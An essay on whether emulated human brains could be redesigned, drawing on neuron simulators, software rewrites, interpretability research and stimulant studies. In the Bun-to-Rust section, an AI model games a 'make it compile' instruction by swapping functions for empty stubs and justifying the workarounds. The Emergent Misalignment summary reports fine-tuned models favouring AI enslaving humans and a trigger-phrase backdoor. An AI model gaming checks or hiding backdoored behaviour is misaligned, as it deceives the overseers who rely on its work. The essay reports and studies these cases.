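Random variation ignores useful information when the system is a computer model. An engineer can calculate, for each setting, how much an error would change if that setting increased slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. She then moves all the settings a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. This is like walking downhill in fog by feeling the slope underfoot, whereas random search is like jumping to 10,000 nearby spots and keeping the lowest.

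Engineers train artificial neural networks this way, using backpropagation, which works backwards through the computation and finds all the slopes in one pass. The usual simulators of brain cells could not do this. *Jaxley* (Deistler, Kadhim and colleagues, 2025) describes one that can. Simulating a fifth of a second of activity in 2,000 detailed neurons with a million synapses took 21 seconds on one graphics processor. Finding the slopes for all 3.2 million settings took 144 seconds. Nudging the settings one at a time and rerunning the simulation each time would have taken more than two years.

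The gradient method's advantage over evolutionary search grows with the number of settings. In a single-neuron model with 19 settings, both methods found good values, but the gradient method needed almost ten times fewer simulations. In a version with 1,390 settings, the gradient method had a good fit within 100 steps, while the evolutionary algorithm's error was still about a hundred times larger after 500 steps. But when the team fitted models to recordings from real mouse neurons and ran many attempts in parallel, the two methods did about equally well.

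Deistler and colleagues also trained simulated circuits on new tasks. A circuit of 20 model neurons learned to report whether a noisy signal had averaged above or below zero over half a second, and was right 99.9% of the time. A larger network, which included 64 neurons with shapes copied from real cells, learned to recognize handwritten digits with 94.2% accuracy. Its settings mostly stayed within their starting ranges, but resetting some groups of them to their original values lowered accuracy, in some cases to the 10% expected from guessing. The skill depended on the particular combination of settings, which could not be seen in their averages.

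This is closer to deliberate change than anything biologists have done with fly or worm circuits, since the team chose a behaviour in advance and altered simulated neurons until they produced it. But the simulated circuits had no earlier job to preserve. An em's neurons already do many jobs, and tuning them for one could damage the others unless the engineer also measured performance on those and included it in the error.

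Tuning a whole em for productivity would also be hard. The longest recordings the team fitted lasted one second, and they expect difficulty with longer ones. A subjective week is about 600,000 seconds. Gradients also require a score that changes smoothly with the settings, and a manager's opinion of an em's work is not a formula. Engineers could train a second model to predict the manager's opinion and tune the em to raise the predicted rating, but this would bring back the problem of gamed scores, and gradients would find ways to game them more efficiently.

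### A few combinations do most of the work

Searching each of a brain's trillions of settings separately would be hopeless, but some evidence suggests that a search wouldn't have to. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of biological processes such as cell division and the daily body clock, with between about ten and more than 200 settings each. In every one, the model's behaviour was extremely sensitive to some combinations of settings and barely affected by others.

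For example, suppose a cell makes a hormone at one rate and destroys it at another. Doubling both rates leaves the hormone's steady level unchanged, while doubling only the production rate doubles the level. Gutenkunst and colleagues call a combination of changes "sloppy" if it has little effect, like doubling both rates, and "stiff" if it has a large effect, like doubling production alone.

To find these combinations in a larger model, they measured χ², the average squared change in the model's behaviour when its settings move away from their published values. For small changes,

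χ² ≈ ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ,

where δᵢ is the change in the logarithm of setting i, and H is a table of numbers showing how strongly each pair of settings affects behaviour together. The eigenvectors of H are the independent combinations, and the eigenvalue λ of each one gives its stiffness. An engineer can move the settings a distance proportional to 1/√λ along a combination before behaviour changes by a given amount. In all but one of the models, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest. The settings could therefore move over a thousand times as far in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest.

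This fits the degeneracy of the lobster's stomach circuit, which keeps its rhythm under very different settings. It also suggests that a search on ems could make progress by exploring far fewer dimensions than there are settings. By comparing thousands of variants, engineers could learn which combinations of settings matter and adjust those directly, without knowing why they matter.

The stiff combinations, however, tend to involve many settings at once, which makes them hard to use as simple controls. In a 48-setting model of how cells respond to growth signals, one prediction depended on 24 settings. Measuring 23 of them to within 25% would have been useless if the last could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. An engineer who changed one setting at a time would therefore learn little. A computer can change thousands together, so this interdependence would hinder an em's engineers much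 less than a surgeon.

None of the 17 models was a model of a brain, and which combinations of settings matter depends on what one measures. White, Tolman and colleagues (2016), in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, found that the mechanisms that matter differ from one experiment to another. A combination that makes no difference to an em's bookkeeping might greatly affect how she grieves. If the firm tests only bookkeeping, the search can vary that combination freely, and her capacity for grief could change without anyone having selected for or against it.

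### Adjustment or redesign?

Search can change a mind that nobody understands. People bred friendly foxes and built better enzymes without understanding how either worked. But the foxes' brains kept their basic organization and the enzymes kept their basic structure. There is reason to expect the same of ems, because search favors changes that help immediately, and most of those are adjustments to a design that already works. In the formula for the expected gain, making changes larger raises the average harm faster than it raises the chance of a big success.

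Evolution eventually reorganized brains, so small steps can add up to deep redesign. One of its two advantages over an early em firm was the number of steps. Perhaps 250,000 generations separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees. A firm that ran as many rounds, with a one-week test in each, would need nearly five calendar years at a thousand times human speed, which is longer than Hanson's whole em era. Stronger selection could reduce the number of rounds, but proper tests of long-term ability would make each round much slower.

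Evolution's other advantage was that it edited the recipe for growing a brain rather than an adult brain. A mutation that makes brain cells divide a few more times gives the animal a larger cortex, and normal development then wires up the extra cells. To make the same change in an adult em, someone would have to decide where billions of new connections should go. The comparison with evolution therefore applies fully only if people can grow ems from a recipe, which Hanson thought early em technology could not do. If they could, a firm could raise about fifty generations a year, almost as many as the foxes have had since 1959, with thousands of variants in each.

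Gradient tuning is a quicker way to do one kind of deep redesign. An engineer could record every signal that enters and leaves an em's visual cortex for a subjective week, then train a cheaper device to give the same outputs for the same inputs. The recordings would show exactly what the device should output at each moment, so the engineer wouldn't need a manager's opinion or a theory of vision. The device would also have to match the region's capacity to learn, and small errors could build up as its outputs affected its later inputs.

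The same method could not rebuild memory, attention and motivation in a new arrangement, because no existing brain works that way, so there would be nothing to record. Early em firms could probably use search to make ems faster, calmer and cheaper to run, and perhaps to replace a few regions that have well-defined inputs and outputs. But a new overall organization would require either a theory of how minds work or a way to grow them from scratch.

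## Is a brain more like old program code or like a trained network?

Hanson's case against deep redesign relies on experience with legacy code. Nearly all of that experience dates from when people rewrote code themselves, and AI models can now do some of that work much faster. A brain may also be more like an artificial neural network than like legacy code. Training, not a programmer, sets the network's connection strengths, called weights. Nobody can read the weights like source code, yet engineers alter such networks every day.

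### Why companies patched old programs

Software rewrites have a reputation for running late. Gergely describes a typical one in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. A team estimates that the rewrite will take nine months. Meanwhile, colleagues keep adding features to the old program, and the team has to add them to the new one too, so after nine months it still has about six months of work left. The rewrite may end only when managers temporarily forbid new features, and it can take more than two years.

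This is a practitioner's rule of thumb, but it explains why a firm might keep patching even a program it understood. The problem would be smaller with an em, because engineers could work on a saved copy that stayed the same however long the project took.

Hanson observes on Overcoming Bias that most code in use today is not an edited version of the first program that did its job, because people have repeatedly written similar systems from scratch. Experience with software therefore suggests that people patch a program for a while and then replace it. But they can replace a payroll program because tax law and employment contracts specify what it has to do, and nobody has a comparable description of what a brain has to do.

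Refactoring, which falls between patching and replacement, means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Hanson considers it expensive but often worthwhile because it delays a complete rewrite.

Redesign can also make a program much less tangled. MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin (2006), in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs*, studied the web browser Mozilla before and after a redesign in 1998. They traced direct and indirect dependencies between files to work out how much of the program a change to a typical file could affect. That share fell from about 17% to under 3%. This was only one project, but its programmers could untangle a large program because they could read it. If brains are similar, tangledness would protect ems from redesign mainly while brains stayed opaque.

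### How AI moved Bun to a new language

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves. Mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. But Sumner thought rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, during which they could improve nothing else, so he would never have attempted it.

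In May 2026, copies of an AI model rewrote Bun, a program with 535,496 lines of code excluding comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the method. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 how to translate each common Zig pattern into Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a written guide. He tried the method on three files before extending it to all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of the model were working at once.

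For each piece of work, one copy wrote the Rust and at least two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and Sumner instructed them to assume the code was wrong. Sumner monitored the output and, when something went wrong, changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At one point, the model was told to make everything compile and began replacing troublesome functions with empty ones and writing long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

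None of the first draft worked. Once the model had sorted out which parts depended on which, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and the copies worked through them. Next they worked on passing Bun's tests, which programmers had written in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. The tests made more than a million checks on each major operating system. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner adopted the Rust version once every test passed on all six platforms, with none deleted or skipped. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

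The tests missed some mistakes. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked before the port and failed after it, and says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a safety check contained an instruction the program needed. Zig always ran that instruction, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished program. In another case, the model put in a temporary value and never replaced it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit.

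Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, offers some outside confirmation that the port is in use. He found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public in his own copy of Anthropic's coding tool. Gergely thinks other firms could repeat the process if they had a motivated engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing how well it would work.

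### A port keeps the design

Sumner asked for a Rust program that looked as if a machine had translated the Zig code line by line. He wanted the same architecture, so that anyone who understood the old code would understand the new code. The port therefore resembles emulating a brain and supports Hanson's view that copying a complicated system is easier than reworking it.

But the move also made later changes easier. The team had tried to fix certain memory leaks in the Zig version, but the fix was never used, partly because Zig has no automatic way to clean up memory, which made it hard to be confident in the fix. In Rust, the team fixed the leaks. After 2,000 test builds, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one 609. A brain might likewise be easier to improve after being moved to a computer, even if the move itself improved nothing. It is too early to know whether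 Bun's new code will age well, which would also bear on Hanson's prediction that code written by code rots faster.

Google's engineers report a smaller gain from AI on more routine work. *Migrating Code at Scale with LLMs at Google* (Ziftci et al., 2025) describes 39 migrations, many of them to allow longer identification numbers, that three developers carried out over twelve months. A language model generated about 74% of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as earlier manual migrations. They were judging their own company's tool, but even if their estimate is right, halving the time is a much smaller gain than doing a year's work in 11 days, so Bun may be an unusually favourable case.

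### Code whose source is lost

Google and Bun both had source code. An em would be more like a program that survives only as object code. A decompiler turns object code back into something like source code, and language models have made decompiling more effective. To train such models, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Decompile-Bench*, selected about two million functions from 100 million, each as both source and object code. They scored models by compiling the recovered source and checking whether it passed tests. Training on this collection raised the success rate by about 20% compared with training on earlier collections.

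A recovered function may do exactly what the original did and still be hard to understand, because the programmers' names and comments are missing. The model can predict them well because it was trained on a vast number of functions with and without them. For brains, researchers have only a few comparable pairs, such as the wiring of the fly's motion detector and an account of how it works. Sandberg's idea of converting known computations into simulated brain tissue could supply many more. But a model trained on those pairs would learn to interpret circuits designed by people, and evolution may have built its circuits quite differently.

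A person's brain also lacks the specification and automatic checks that helped Sumner. His specification was the published behaviour of an older program called Node.js, which much of Bun has to match. He also had a million automatic checks, each of which recorded what some part of Bun was supposed to do.

The original em could partly make up for this. Engineers could put the original and an altered copy in the same situation and compare what they did. They could also ask the copy whether anything felt wrong, which nobody can do with a payroll program. These checks would work well for a replacement part that was supposed to change nothing. But if engineers wanted an em to think in a new way, the copy would have to differ from the original, and the comparison would not show which differences were improvements. Bun's tests could catch the model's mistakes because people had already decided what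 Bun should do.

### Are learned weights data or code?

The port of Bun is relevant to ems only if a brain resembles code. A reader named Jon Bratseth questioned whether it does, in a comment on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post about the neuroscientist Michael Graziano. Programs consist of code and data, he wrote, and the weights of a neural network are data. Data doesn't rot. A payroll program's list of employees, for example, can change every month for forty years without becoming harder to change. Bratseth argued that a program with learned weights could therefore keep adapting forever.

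He thought a brain would be more like code only if it learned by having some parts observe others, form abstractions about them and then modify them, which seemed far-fetched to him. He also suggested testing for rot by checking whether brain regions interfere with each other more in older people during a particular task, as they should if brains rot, but he hadn't seen such a study. Another reader thought programs rot because programmers find complex code ever harder to understand. A brain changes itself without anyone having to understand it, so the reader saw no reason why it should rot.

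Experiments on artificial networks count against both readers. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. One network was right 89% of the time on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as good as a much simpler network. Long training had made it worse at learning, even though its weights were only numbers that nobody needed to understand and it had no cells to age.

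This somewhat supports Hanson's expectation that ems will become inflexible after a few subjective centuries. But Dohare and colleagues also found a remedy: continually resetting a small fraction of the network's least-used units. If something similar worked in ems, firms would not have to replace old ems with fresh scans. Nobody knows whether it would, because brains may lose flexibility for other reasons, and resetting an em's rarely used neurons might erase memories she values, such as her wedding.

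### Opaque networks that are cheap to change

Engineers fine-tune a trained network by training it a little more on new examples. They don't need to know which weights do what, because the training procedure calculates how to change each one. Fine-tuning a large language model can take only a few thousand examples, a tiny fraction of the text used in the original training. So the fact that nobody understands a system doesn't by itself show that nobody can usefully change it.

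People can also prune a network by removing large parts of it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) deleted whole layers from several language models and then retrained them briefly. They could remove up to about half the layers of some models before the models became much worse at answering questions, whereas few payroll programs would still work with half their lines deleted.

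Such results depend on what the researchers test. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers removed a particular set of internal patterns from Claude, the company's language model. These patterns made up less than a tenth of the model's activity. Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success on problems that required several steps of reasoning fell almost to zero, a loss that an employer who tested only its fluency would have missed.

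Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the new examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including some in favour of AI enslaving humans, while the original model gave none. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

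To find the cause, the researchers trained two comparison models, and both gave almost no such answers. One was fine-tuned on secure code. The other was fine-tuned on the same insecure code, but with the requests rewritten so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Since the insecure code was the same, the effect depended on what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever was replying. In another version, the researchers put the flaws only in examples that contained a trigger phrase. That model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present but seldom otherwise, so a routine test could have missed the change.

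One explanation of the effect, proposed in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that fine-tuning on insecure code erodes the internal structures that keep a model's behaviour acceptable. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) found internal patterns associated with different characters, and a pattern for a toxic character influenced the effect most. On their account, fine-tuning strengthens a character the model could already play. They also found that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

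The spillover is evidence for Hanson because it shows that the parts of a trained network can be tangled enough for a narrow change to have wide and unwelcome effects, as he expects in a brain. An em trained to hide the small print from customers might also start lying to her colleagues. But his argument requires these side effects to be hard to find and fix as well as common. In these networks, researchers could find them with a list of questions and remove most of them with a few hundred examples. They could do this because they knew what an acceptable answer looked like, whereas an em's employer might notice a change in her character only after years.

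Teaching an em something is also an obvious counterpart to fine-tuning, and Hanson already assumes that firms will do this. Tuning her brain cells directly by gradients would be new, and there the comparison with a trained network is less favourable. Fine-tuning a network repeats the procedure that created it. Gradient methods had no part in producing an adult brain, which came from evolution, development and decades of experience, so there is less reason to expect them to alter it smoothly.

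### Reading and editing a language model

Trained networks are more useful to critics of Hanson's argument if people can learn to understand them at least partly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a method for reading some of what goes on inside one. The paper is among the best evidence so far about how much of a large trained network people can explain.

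A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, which are often whole words. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers that each add something to it. In the notation used here, h_ℓ is the list at layer ℓ, and h_final is the list after the last layer. A fixed table, W_U, turns the final list into a score for every token that might come next.

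To interpret a list partway through, the researchers calculate how a small change in it would alter the final list, both at that point in the text and at later points. They average the result over a thousand passages:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ.

Then they use this average in place of all the remaining layers:

word scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are those that the pattern generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging is important because it separates this general tendency from the effect of the pattern in one particular sentence. The researchers call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for the table of slopes.

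When a version of Claude was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" partway through the computation, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The "spider" pattern could have been a by-product, like the misleading rhythms that Jonas and Kording found in their microprocessor. To test this, the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6.

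In another experiment, the researchers asked the model for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, each time replacing its pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The model answered Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to these patterns as to ordinary ones. This resembles the sharing of parts that Hanson treats as an obstacle to redesigning a brain, but here it meant that one edit changed all four answers correctly.

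Other functions were separate. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could continue it, name the language or name a famous author who wrote in it. When the researchers replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it called the language French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Practised skills such as grammar apparently don't use the shared patterns. An engineer who wanted to change both the reasoning and the writing would have to edit the model in at least two places.

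Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to devise a new way of training. They thought that if a model reasons with patterns for text it might produce, then training it to produce certain text could change how it reasons. They trained a model to respond with certain ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations even without the interruption. Removing the newly trained patterns largely undid the improvement, which suggests that the patterns caused it. A partial explanation of a network thus led to a new way of changing it, as Hanson's critics expect to happen with brains.

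The method leaves most of the network unexplained. The patterns it finds hold only a few dozen concepts at a time, it mostly misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its output is nearly meaningless for roughly the first third of the layers. The researchers say it captures the underlying structure only approximately. Anthropic was also studying its own models, though it has released the code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

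Researchers might be able to build a similar lens for an em, because they could reset her and run her through a thousand conversations while calculating which patterns made her more likely to say each word. This would be much harder than it is for a language model, where signals pass through the layers once for each token and end in a list of word scores. A brain's signals keep looping back, and its speech comes out as commands to the muscles of the mouth and throat.

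Even a tool that showed perfectly what a network represents would not be enough to redesign it deeply. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in a language model's internal representations changes one step in its current processing but leaves the network itself unchanged. Engineers who want a model with a substantially different organization usually design a new network and train it from the start, which they can do because they have the training procedure and the text. The makers of an em would have neither the procedure for growing a brain nor a way to give a new one the childhood experience it would need.

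### Where each comparison fits

Hanson has discussed both comparisons. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast about AI, he discusses how ems differ from language models and how human brains resemble legacy software, and later returns to rot in software and brains. In another interview, Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he gives his main reason for treating ems differently from language models. He says that the space of possible AIs is vast and that even now language models could turn into many different things, while ems are much easier to predict because people already know so much about human brains, including their inclinations and the trade-offs they involve.

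This is a good reason to expect the first ems to be like people, but a weaker reason to expect the same of later ems, because knowledge of human brains only helps to predict minds that still resemble them. If engineers could alter ems as freely as they alter language models, ems could also turn into many different things, and Hanson would lose the advantage he claims for his forecast. So he can't use the predictability of ems as evidence that they would resist redesign, because that predictability depends on their resisting it.

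Some parts of an emulated brain may resist redesign better than others. What a person has learned, such as contract law or a dislike of her former boss, is stored across many connections and seems more like a network's weights than like old program code. Experience with networks suggests that firms could change such things by training, without understanding them. The changes would often spill over, but firms could correct the spillover if they noticed it. Hanson is right that what a person has learned is tangled, but its opacity would give an em little protection.

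The brain's learning machinery is more like old code. Evolution built it gradually, it contains many specialized parts, and no one can retrain it by showing it examples, because it determines how the brain learns from them. Experience with legacy software is therefore the better guide, though after Bun it supports a narrower conclusion than Hanson draws. A shortage of programmers' time no longer has to prevent the redesign of large, tangled programs. Redesign can still be impractical when nobody has the source code or can say what the program is supposed to do, and both problems still apply to the machinery of a human brain. AI could help with the first by explaining more circuits. It would have a harder time providing tests for a redesigned brain, because someone would first have to decide what counts as working for a mind with a new organization.

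## How much could small adjustments change a person?

An em could keep the whole organization of a human brain and still stop behaving like a human. Hanson's argument against deep redesign doesn't rule this out, because he accepts that engineers will tweak ems, and a tweak to something as basic as desire or attention might change nearly everything a person does.

### Alexander's single-minded workers

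Scott Alexander made this case in 2016 in *Book Review: Age of Em*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He accepts Hanson's assumption that engineers could make only minor changes, and compares them to people who know no web programming but can work out how to change a page's background colour. Many of the tweaks would imitate psychiatric drugs. Alexander expects them to be much stronger and more versatile than real drugs, for three reasons:

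1. Ems have no bodies, so nobody has to worry about a drug's effects on the heart or liver.
2. Engineers could apply the effect to one small region of the brain and leave the rest alone.
3. They could run controlled trials on thousands of copies, and reload from backup any that died.

Alexander then describes three tweaks. The first is suppressing the sex drive, which Hanson had already allowed for, perhaps with a switch that ems controlled themselves. Alexander says he could suppress it today with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil, and he expects this tweak to happen about ten minutes into the em era.

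The next tweak is a permanent stimulant. Drugs such as Adderall focus people on their task, and he thinks their main drawbacks, addiction and damage to health, would hardly matter for a mind that has a backup copy and no body. If an em began to wonder about philosophy at work, her employer would raise her dose rather than fire her.

The last tweak is control of the brain's reward centres, often called wireheading. Alexander thinks that if ems could switch on their own pleasure, nobody would need to ask whether they had enough leisure. If their bosses controlled it instead, the ems would be worse off than slaves. He sees almost no difference between a workforce with all three tweaks and an economy of pure software that grows without serving any human purpose.

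His three reasons do not rule out every side effect. An em's brain could come to depend on a stimulant if her simulated cells adapt to it as real cells do. Her employer could reload an earlier copy, but that copy would lack everything she had learned since it was saved. This loss would matter far more for a lawyer halfway through a long case than for an em who answers routine questions.

### Hanson's defence of distraction

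In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that Alexander underrates what human habits do. These habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects competitive firms to "repair, reform, and repurpose" them instead of throwing them out. He gives several examples. Workers who take breaks get more done, and the gain doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind neglects the immediate task but searches for hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and handle office politics. Love and sex help people form and maintain relationships.

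Suppose an em is checking a contract when her attention drifts to something the client said last month, and she realizes that clause 14 contradicts it. An em on Alexander's stimulants might finish sooner but miss the contradiction.

Hanson also uses Alexander as an example. Alexander has a demanding full-time job and still writes long, careful essays. Hanson doubts he would get more done if drugs made him forget sex and stopped his mind from wandering. Employers in an em economy would want many copies of him much as he is.

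Hanson treats their disagreement as mainly about value, and says that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's main claims. But they also disagree about the facts, since Alexander predicts that ems would not fall in love and Hanson predicts that they would.

The reply works better for some ems than for others. Hanson expects many copies to exist only for a single task lasting about an hour. Such a copy has no relationships to maintain, no career to advance and little time to notice an opportunity. An employer would lose much less by narrowing her mind than that of a manager who works with the same people for decades. So Alexander's prediction is most plausible for short-lived copies, and Hanson's is most plausible for ems with long careers.

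Hanson's position on sex is also less firm than his reply suggests. In *The Age of Em*, he writes that tweaks might greatly reduce sexual desire without reducing productivity, and that many of the most productive ems might accept them. He assumes the desire will persist, partly because pair bonding is so deeply embedded in human nature and partly for convenience, because the consequences of suppressing sex are harder to work out. Convenience is a sensible reason to study a scenario, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen.

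### Rest without taking a break

Hanson bases his claim about breaks on measurements of fatigue. In a passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he reports that mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. An hour of work would therefore lower performance by 6%, and six minutes of rest would restore it. By these figures, breaks should take up about a tenth of the working day.

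This supports his view that breaks are not merely a concession to lazy workers. But an employer of ems might need to give a break only once. In Alexander's example, a surgeon em sleeps well for one night, and her employer then saves a copy of her. Each morning a fresh copy starts work. When she tires, she finishes her current operation, the employer deletes her, and another rested copy takes over, so none of the copies ever needs to sleep. The employer could do the same with a holiday.

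Replacing a tired em with a rested copy works only when nothing has to carry over from one copy to the next. Where it does work, employers have less reason to alter an em's brain, because they would gain little from a tweak that abolished tiredness. The ems would still have ordinary human minds, though they would lead very strange lives.

### What stimulants do to hard thinking

Alexander's prediction about stimulants is easier to test than the others, because people already take stimulants to work harder. In *Not so smart?* (2023), Bowman, Coghill and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 35 a capsule in each of four sessions, at least a week apart. Three capsules contained a stimulant (methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil) and one was a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which was which.

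Ninety minutes later, the volunteers worked on "knapsack" problems. In each problem, they saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had up to four minutes to choose the most valuable set within a weight limit. These problems are hard because taking the best-looking item first often leads to a worse total. A manager deciding which projects to fund from a fixed budget faces the same kind of choice.

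The volunteers found the best answer about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference. But the average value of their answers fell slightly on the drugs, even though they worked harder. Under methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones under the placebo. They also moved about six more items in and out of the knapsack per problem than under the placebo, and about seven more under dextroamphetamine. The increases under modafinil were smaller and not statistically significant.

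The quality of the volunteers' effort, measured as the average gain in value per move, fell under all three drugs. The drop was as large as if the problems had been 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. The volunteers seemed to become less systematic. The first full knapsack they tried had less in common with the best possible one, and they then spent more time rearranging it.

Volunteers whose moves were better than average under the placebo were also usually worse than average under a stimulant, and vice versa. This matters for ems because employers would copy the most able people they could find. Each second of running an em also costs money, so an employer would pay for the extra time and get slightly worse answers.

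The experiment supports Hanson's suspicion that more effort may not produce more useful work, but it is weaker evidence against Alexander's ems. The volunteers took one standard dose that reached the whole brain. An employer could test thousands of doses on thousands of brain regions and keep the combination that made an em most productive. Many jobs also consist of much more routine tasks than a knapsack problem, and persistence alone might help with those.

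Other studies of healthy people give a mixed picture:

- According to *The Dark Side of “Smart Drugs”*, methylphenidate increased students' interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises.
- *Pills or Push-Ups?* reports that modafinil consistently improves attention. It seems to help weaker performers more than strong ones, and may impair creative and flexible thinking.
- Amphetamine and methylphenidate help people learn, mainly when researchers test their memory after a delay, as *The impact of neuroscience on society* explains.
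- *Social Policy and Cognitive Enhancement* concludes that no general verdict on these drugs is possible, because each drug and dose has different effects.

The result on interest is closest to what Alexander fears, since it suggests that a drug can change what a person finds worth doing. The results on memory suggest a more ordinary use. A firm might give an em a stimulant while she studied contract law, turn it off when she qualified, and sell copies of her that run without it.

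Even an effect confined to one region can still do harm. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh, who passed a weak electric current through people's skulls as they learned to work with numbers. Stimulating one area of the brain helped them learn, but made what they had learned less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. An engineer might avoid the trade-off by boosting the first area during training and the second afterwards, but only if the two effects can be separated in time, which this result alone doesn't establish.

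### Which tweaks would evolution have missed?

Hanson's reply assumes that human habits survived because they were useful. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) offered a way to judge when that assumption fails, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who proposes to enhance human beings should be able to explain why, if the change is a good idea, people have not already evolved that way. If they have no good answer, the change probably has a hidden drawback.

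In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) accept three kinds of answer to the question of why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement: altered tradeoffs, value discordance and evolutionary incapacity.

Tradeoffs change when conditions change. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, so when food was scarce, a more active brain could use more energy than its benefits justified. The extra energy use matters much less to someone with plenty of food.

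Value discordance means that people want something evolution did not favour. For example, humans did not evolve a way to turn off their fertility at will, because it would not have helped them leave more descendants, but many people are glad to have contraceptives.

Evolutionary incapacity covers changes that natural selection could not make, or has not had time to make. The human appendix may be an example. Removing it entirely might have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so evolution could not get rid of it gradually.

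Bostrom and colleagues were writing about biological humans. An em differs from her ancestors far more than a modern office worker does, because she needs no food and reproduces when somebody copies her. Applying the challenge to her gives roughly these results:

| Tweak | Why people did not evolve this way | Would it suit an em's employer? |
|---|---|---|
| No hunger | Hunger kept people alive | Yes, since an em needs no food |
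| More mental effort | Effort used scarce energy | Probably |
| Less awareness of surroundings | People had to notice predators and enemies | Partly, since awareness also helps in spotting problems |
| Less sleep | Sleep has functions that scientists poorly understand | Unclear |
| Weaker sex drive | People without one left fewer children | Probably, unless love helps her work |
| Constant contentment | Dissatisfaction prevented complacency | Doubtful, since complacency is still a cost |
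| Devotion to an employer | Other people would have exploited it | Yes |

Mental effort is an example of a tradeoff that emulation would alter. If the emulation software calculates every cell at every moment, an em costs about the same to run whether she is concentrating or daydreaming. Any reluctance to think hard that evolved only to save energy would then serve no purpose. Ems would also escape the limits that food and the width of the birth canal set on brain size, but employers would still have to pay for the computing that each extra neuron needs.

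Alexander and Hanson differ most over attention. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that our ancestors had to keep scanning for danger and seldom needed to focus on a page of text for hours. They think drugs such as methylphenidate can shift the balance towards sustained focus and away from more relaxed, meandering thought. Alexander could reasonably say that an em in a virtual office has no predators to watch for. Hanson could reply that a mind that scans for predators also scans for mistakes in a contract. The results on knapsack problems suggest that increasing persistence can damage something else that hard thinking needs.

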